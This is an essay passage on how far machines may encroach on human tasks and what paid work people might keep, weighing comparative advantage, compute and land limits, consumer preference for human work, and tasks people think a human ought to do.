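Machines rarely lose an ability once engineers know how to build it, so the set of tasks they can do is very unlikely to be smaller in ten years than it is now. A forecaster can be confident of this without knowing how quickly task encroachment will proceed.

Lists of tasks that are safe from machines deserve distrust, because machines now do at least part of everything that Autor and colleagues called non-routine in 2003. Any new list should include the reason each task is safe, since that affects how long it is likely to stay safe. High cost protects a task only until prices fall, scarce data until somebody pays to collect more, and a law until voters change their minds. A preference for human company may last much longer, but in that case people could keep the work even if machines were already better at it.

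Forecasters should give most of their attention to the tasks that machines will master last, because machines won't outperform people at everything until they have mastered those too. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each year machines have a 5 per cent chance of mastering each remaining one, independently of the others. A task takes 20 years to master on average, but the last of the 100 takes about a century. If the same work is divided into 1,000 tasks, the expected wait for the last is about 146 years. Tasks aren't really independent, since a single advance such as the language model can let machines master thousands of them at once, which would shorten the wait considerably. Even so, the average time per task is a poor guide to when machines will have mastered them all.

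Two people can accept the idea of task encroachment and still disagree about whether machines will outperform people at everything by 2031 or only after 2116. To choose between these dates, forecasters need to know how quickly machines are improving at the tasks where progress is slowest, and how far they still have to go. METR's record of time horizons gives some of that information for software, but forecasters have no comparable data on helping a frail person out of a bath.

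## What people would do if machines were better at everything

People could still have paid work even after machines became more productive than them at every economically useful task. Susskind gives three reasons, which he calls limits, though he sees a weakness in each. General equilibrium limits leave people the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. Preference limits leave them the tasks that customers would rather have a person do, and moral limits leave them those that people think a human ought to do.

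### What comparative advantage is worth

Susskind admits that the work left to people in general equilibrium, when wages and prices in all markets have adjusted to one another, might not pay enough to live on.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B, and a person can make one unit of A or two of B. The machine is 100 times as productive at A but only 25 times as productive at B, so the person's comparative advantage is in B. No customer will pay more for a unit than it costs to have a machine make it, which limits how much the person can earn.

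| | Machine-hour rents for $1 | Machine-hour rents for $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price of one unit of A | 1 cent | $5 |
| Highest price of one unit of B | 2 cents | $10 |
| Most a person can earn in an hour making A | 1 cent | $5 |
| Most a person can earn in an hour making B | 4 cents | $20 |

An hour of human work on B saves one twenty-fifth of a machine-hour, so a person can earn at most 4 per cent of the hourly rent of a machine. Someone who needs $10 an hour to live on could earn it only if machines were scarce enough to rent for at least $250 an hour.

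Four cents an hour may still be enough to live on. At the prices in the table, an hour's pay buys four units of A or two of B whatever the machine's rent, which is at least as much as the person could make alone. If people needed only A and B, cheap machines would not make them poorer. But they could become poorer if they also need things that machines cannot make more of, such as land. If a small flat still costs $1,000 a month because of the land under it, a tenant earning $20 an hour has to work 50 hours to pay for it, while one earning 4 cents an hour has to work 25,000.

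### Whether machines would stay scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks machines could stay scarce enough for people to earn good wages. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, first published in 2024) imagines an AI whose computing time is worth $1,000 when it sees a patient and $2,000 when it does electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but it still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith argues that no amount of computing power would change this, since a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it, and that people might then happily pay $300 for a haircut.

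The example describes an economy that has not finished adjusting. While engineering pays twice as much as medicine, the owners of computers will put more of them into engineering, and the price of engineering will fall. Once the two pay about the same, owners will start using some of the computers for medicine.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes a general version of this argument. He assumes that engineers have learned how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The economy cannot keep growing without more of what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. It can keep growing without more supplementary work, which possibly includes hospitality and live performance.

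Any bottleneck work left to people alone would hold back everything else, as Jones's weak links do. Machines therefore end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. Machines eventually become like a very large country trading with a small one. The large country makes both goods, and its costs set their prices.

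If there is only one kind of worker and all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's formula for output comes down to

Y = p · (Q + c · H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replace one worker at the most demanding thing he or she does, and p is the output from one unit of compute. The wage is p · c, the value of the compute that a worker saves. The labour share is

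c · H / (Q + c · H)

Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace the whole workforce. With 100 units of compute in use, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive a tenth, and with 9,900 units a hundredth, although their wage has not changed. Workers can't avoid this by moving to supplementary work, because companies would automate that too if it began to pay more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

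In this model, Smith is right that abundant computers do not drive wages to zero, but wrong to expect wages to rise with national income. Susskind's model gives a wage of zero because its machines improve forever, whereas Restrepo assumes that the compute needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. Neither economist can show which assumption is right.

Wages can also fall without anyone losing their job. In a simulation with 14 workers, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that when companies staffed by AI enter the market, everyone stays employed, but specialists' wages fall by 30 per cent and coordinators' by 46 per cent. The human workers in the simulation are still more capable than the AI.

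### Whether workers would be better off

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages outside must be at least as high. The argument covers only workers' total earnings, and some workers could lose heavily.

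The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that workers might still lose as the economy moves from today's partial automation to full automation. They also doubt that employers would keep paying workers the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

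People in the zone without AI would need land, energy and materials, and AI companies would be bidding for the same things. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are limited, but he expects AI to help expand their supply. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. He adds land to a standard production function:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

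Here L is labour, including machines that work like people, K is other capital, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. If L and K both grow by a factor of m while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of m^(−c). If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in L and K would halve the wage, and doubling A would restore it.

Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years. But he doubts that technology can improve forever, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once it stopped improving, competition could push pay down to the cost of running a machine worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. The model doesn't predict when this would happen, but Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three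 chance within 100. He notes that people could live on dividends or government payments instead of wages.

Smith sees the same danger. He writes that horses lost out when cars could make better use of the urban land and human effort that horses needed. He therefore wants governments to limit how much land and energy data centres can take, and expects they would do so before people starved. So his optimism about wages depends on politics as well as comparative advantage.

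There are also reasons to think full automation would take a long time. Thompson and colleagues show that annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–18, though the parallel chips used for AI kept improving quickly for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's equations to distinguish mental from physical work. If physical tasks need far more compute than mental ones, people can keep doing them for a long time and the labour share stays above zero. People keep these tasks forever only if the compute required is infinite or the supply of compute stops growing.

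Restrepo finds that how wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, automation is gradual and each group's wages change smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can change suddenly, and workers take an abrupt pay cut when machines become able to do the last of their tasks.

### Work that people want a person to do

Susskind's second limit, which would matter even if machines could do everything, is that people sometimes care how something came about as well as what they get. He says their reasons can be aesthetic, as when they admire the Sistine Chapel partly because a man painted it. They can also be about achievement, as when people want to see a person run faster than other people, or empathy, as when someone wants another person to share in their suffering.

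Chess is his example of achievement. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted contests between teams of people and computers, and for a time such teams could beat a computer playing alone. Susskind says it is no longer clear that the human adds anything. People kept playing and watching ordinary chess, and in 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the game was more popular than at any time since the world championship match of 1972. Far fewer people watch the championships held between computers.

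Chess shows that people can stay interested in human achievement even after machines have completely surpassed it. The example is less encouraging for jobs, because millions of people can watch the same few champions, and only a small number of players can live on prize money. Teaching chess employs more people, but a computer can also teach. Sport, like chess, has a large audience and few stars.

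Empathy could support many more jobs, since a nurse cannot sit with a million patients at once. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a human was involved. He expects people to spend more on them as machines make other things cheap. His example, reported in Fortune (2026), is Starbucks, which cut staff and automated for years, then hired more baristas and had them write notes on cups. Starbucks also brought back ceramic mugs and comfortable seats, so the example is weak evidence about what customers will pay for human contact.

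Restrepo doubts that a "human touch" would protect much work. He imagines an AI that performs as well as the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He argues that enough compute could make up for whatever the machine lacked. His argument is persuasive for a patient who wants to stop feeling anxious, but it fails for sport. Spectators would not see a faster robot as a better sprinter because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, human struggle is part of what they pay to watch.

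If no amount of compute can replace the person, the wage has no ceiling, and pay depends on the share of income that people spend on human work. Workers in rich countries now receive roughly 60 per cent of national income. If people spent only 5 per cent of a larger national income on work that had to be human, total pay would match today's once the economy was 12 times its present size. That would take about 125 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or 26 years at 10 per cent. The relational sector could therefore support workers once the economy was that rich, but it might not in the decades before.

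### Whether buyers pay more for human work

Experiments have had mixed results on how much people will pay for human work. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies of German-speaking listeners. In the last, 1,248 participants heard pop and electronic dance songs made by people or by AI, and only some were told which they were hearing. Listeners liked the AI songs better. Learning that a song came from AI made them less willing to pay for it or hear it again, mainly for pop songs. In an earlier experiment with dance music, the label made no difference to listeners' ratings.

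What people say about AI work can also differ from what they do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson asked 654 people to judge a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. People rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it, but they were willing to pay just as much, and do just as much work, to read the ending. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for AI writing than for human writing. Abel and Johnson take this as a sign that many people don't realise their opinions and choices differ.

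Many such experiments use a single song or story. *No silver lining* (2025) reported that consumers in a laboratory experiment with artworks were indifferent between human and AI production. Some of the same researchers planned a further test in *Valuing AI Art* (2026), using real auctions of prints and of mugs printed with short poems. They choose items whose origin people cannot detect and give each bidder £12 to spend. They predict that bids will be lower when bidders know that AI made the item, despite the earlier finding.

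Data from real markets cover more buyers, but the reasons for their choices are harder to see. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam of an online shop that sells stock images. From December 2022 the shop allowed AI images in some of its markets if sellers labelled them. Total sales in those markets rose by 39 per cent relative to the others, while purchases of non-AI images fell and the number of artists working without AI dropped by 23 per cent. The label did not put these buyers off, and many of them wanted a picture for a blog post or a pamphlet, so they had little reason to care who made it.

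Music seems to show the opposite. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, from April 2026, reports that nearly 75,000 AI tracks were being uploaded to the streaming service each day. By October the number was nearly 90,000, and AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Yet they accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, played by software rather than listeners. If that were still true, people listening to AI music would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

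These figures do not show that listeners prefer human music. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so people rarely come across them. Most new songs, human or AI, find few listeners because they compete with decades of familiar music. In a blind test for Deezer, 97 per cent of people could not tell AI songs from a human one. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI bands on Spotify were getting millions of streams from listeners who had not been told how the music was made. People who want human music can support it only if somebody tells them which music is human.

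Tastes may change as well. Susskind thinks few people would choose a human process regardless of the result. A patient may like a family doctor but still choose a machine that makes far fewer mistakes. He also suggests that people could come to prefer machine art, because an AI might draw on more human experience than any one composer could have. A premium for human work measured in 2024 or 2026 therefore cannot show what people will pay once machines have been better for a generation.

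### Feeling as a boundary

Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. He thinks machines already outperform people in many tests of cognitive empathy but have made "no progress" in affective empathy, and he expects none until somebody builds a machine that is in some sense conscious.

Susskind distrusts lines between human and machine abilities, but he can draw this one without repeating the mistake he found in Autor's argument. He objected to the older boundaries because a machine could get the same result by another method. That objection works for diagnosis, where a patient mainly wants to know what is wrong. But if a dying person wants company from someone who feels their suffering, the feeling is part of what they want, so a machine without feelings cannot provide it by any method.

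His claim that machines have made no progress is harder to defend. Researchers can measure how well a system identifies an expression of grief, but they have no agreed way to tell whether it feels grief, so they cannot show whether there has been progress. Susskind also cannot assume that feeling requires something like a human brain, since he has argued that machines need not work as people do. The boundary he draws rests on a theory of what machines lack, which is the kind of boundary he warns against. He uses the word "until", so he is not claiming that the boundary is permanent, but nobody knows how to tell when the condition has been met.

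Demand for human workers may depend more on whether customers believe machines have feelings than on whether machines have them. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. He recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some people who feel that a machine cares about them will stop paying for human company, even if the machine feels nothing. Others may keep paying people because they refuse to believe that any machine has feelings, even if some machines do.

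Susskind's definition of AGI has a further problem. If providing comfort as someone who has feelings is an economically useful task, machines without feelings are not better than people at every such task. They can meet the definition only if one describes the task by its result, such as a calmer patient, and treats the wish for a human as a preference about how to achieve that result. Forecasters who do not say which description they are using may disagree about whether machines meet the definition, even when they agree on everything the machines can do.

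### Tasks people think a human ought to do

A preference for a human barista is a matter of taste, but many people think it would be wrong for a machine to send someone to prison, even if they liked the result. Susskind's other examples include firing a weapon, making a life-or-death medical decision, and alignment, which is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most researchers assume that people should do alignment work, although OpenAI planned in 2022 to train AI systems to do some of the research.

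Some arguments for reserving these tasks for people depend on outcomes, such as the argument that a human judge can explain why they passed a sentence and a machine cannot. These arguments weaken as machines improve. Susskind points out that a doctor who is pressed to explain a diagnosis will eventually appeal to judgement or instinct, and that a future machine may give reasons that are easier to follow.

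Other arguments depend on the process rather than the result, so they would still apply however good machines became. Some philosophers think that only a person can make a moral judgement or take responsibility for one. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that there is solidarity when one human judges another, because both are rational beings.

Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 20 of every 1,000 defendants, and a machine would wrongly imprison 15. Someone who thinks both process and outcome matter might accept five extra mistakes to keep a human judge. If the machine would wrongly imprison only one, keeping the human would mean 19 extra mistakes, and many supporters of human judges would change their minds. People who care only about process would not, but Susskind expects that even they will find their view harder to hold as the number of avoidable mistakes grows.

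Some laws already reserve decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software alone to deny coverage for treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The law will still apply even if software becomes more accurate than doctors, unless legislators change it.

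A law that requires a human to make a decision may not create much work. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If software prepares each case and a doctor only has to approve it, one doctor can do work that once took hundreds. A rule that specified how long doctors must spend on each case, or what they must examine, would preserve more jobs but reduce the savings from automation.

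Even tasks that remain fully human may employ few people or pay little. Many people would object to replacing judges or juries with machines, but the United States has only about 30,000 state judges, and its federal courts pay jurors $50 a day.
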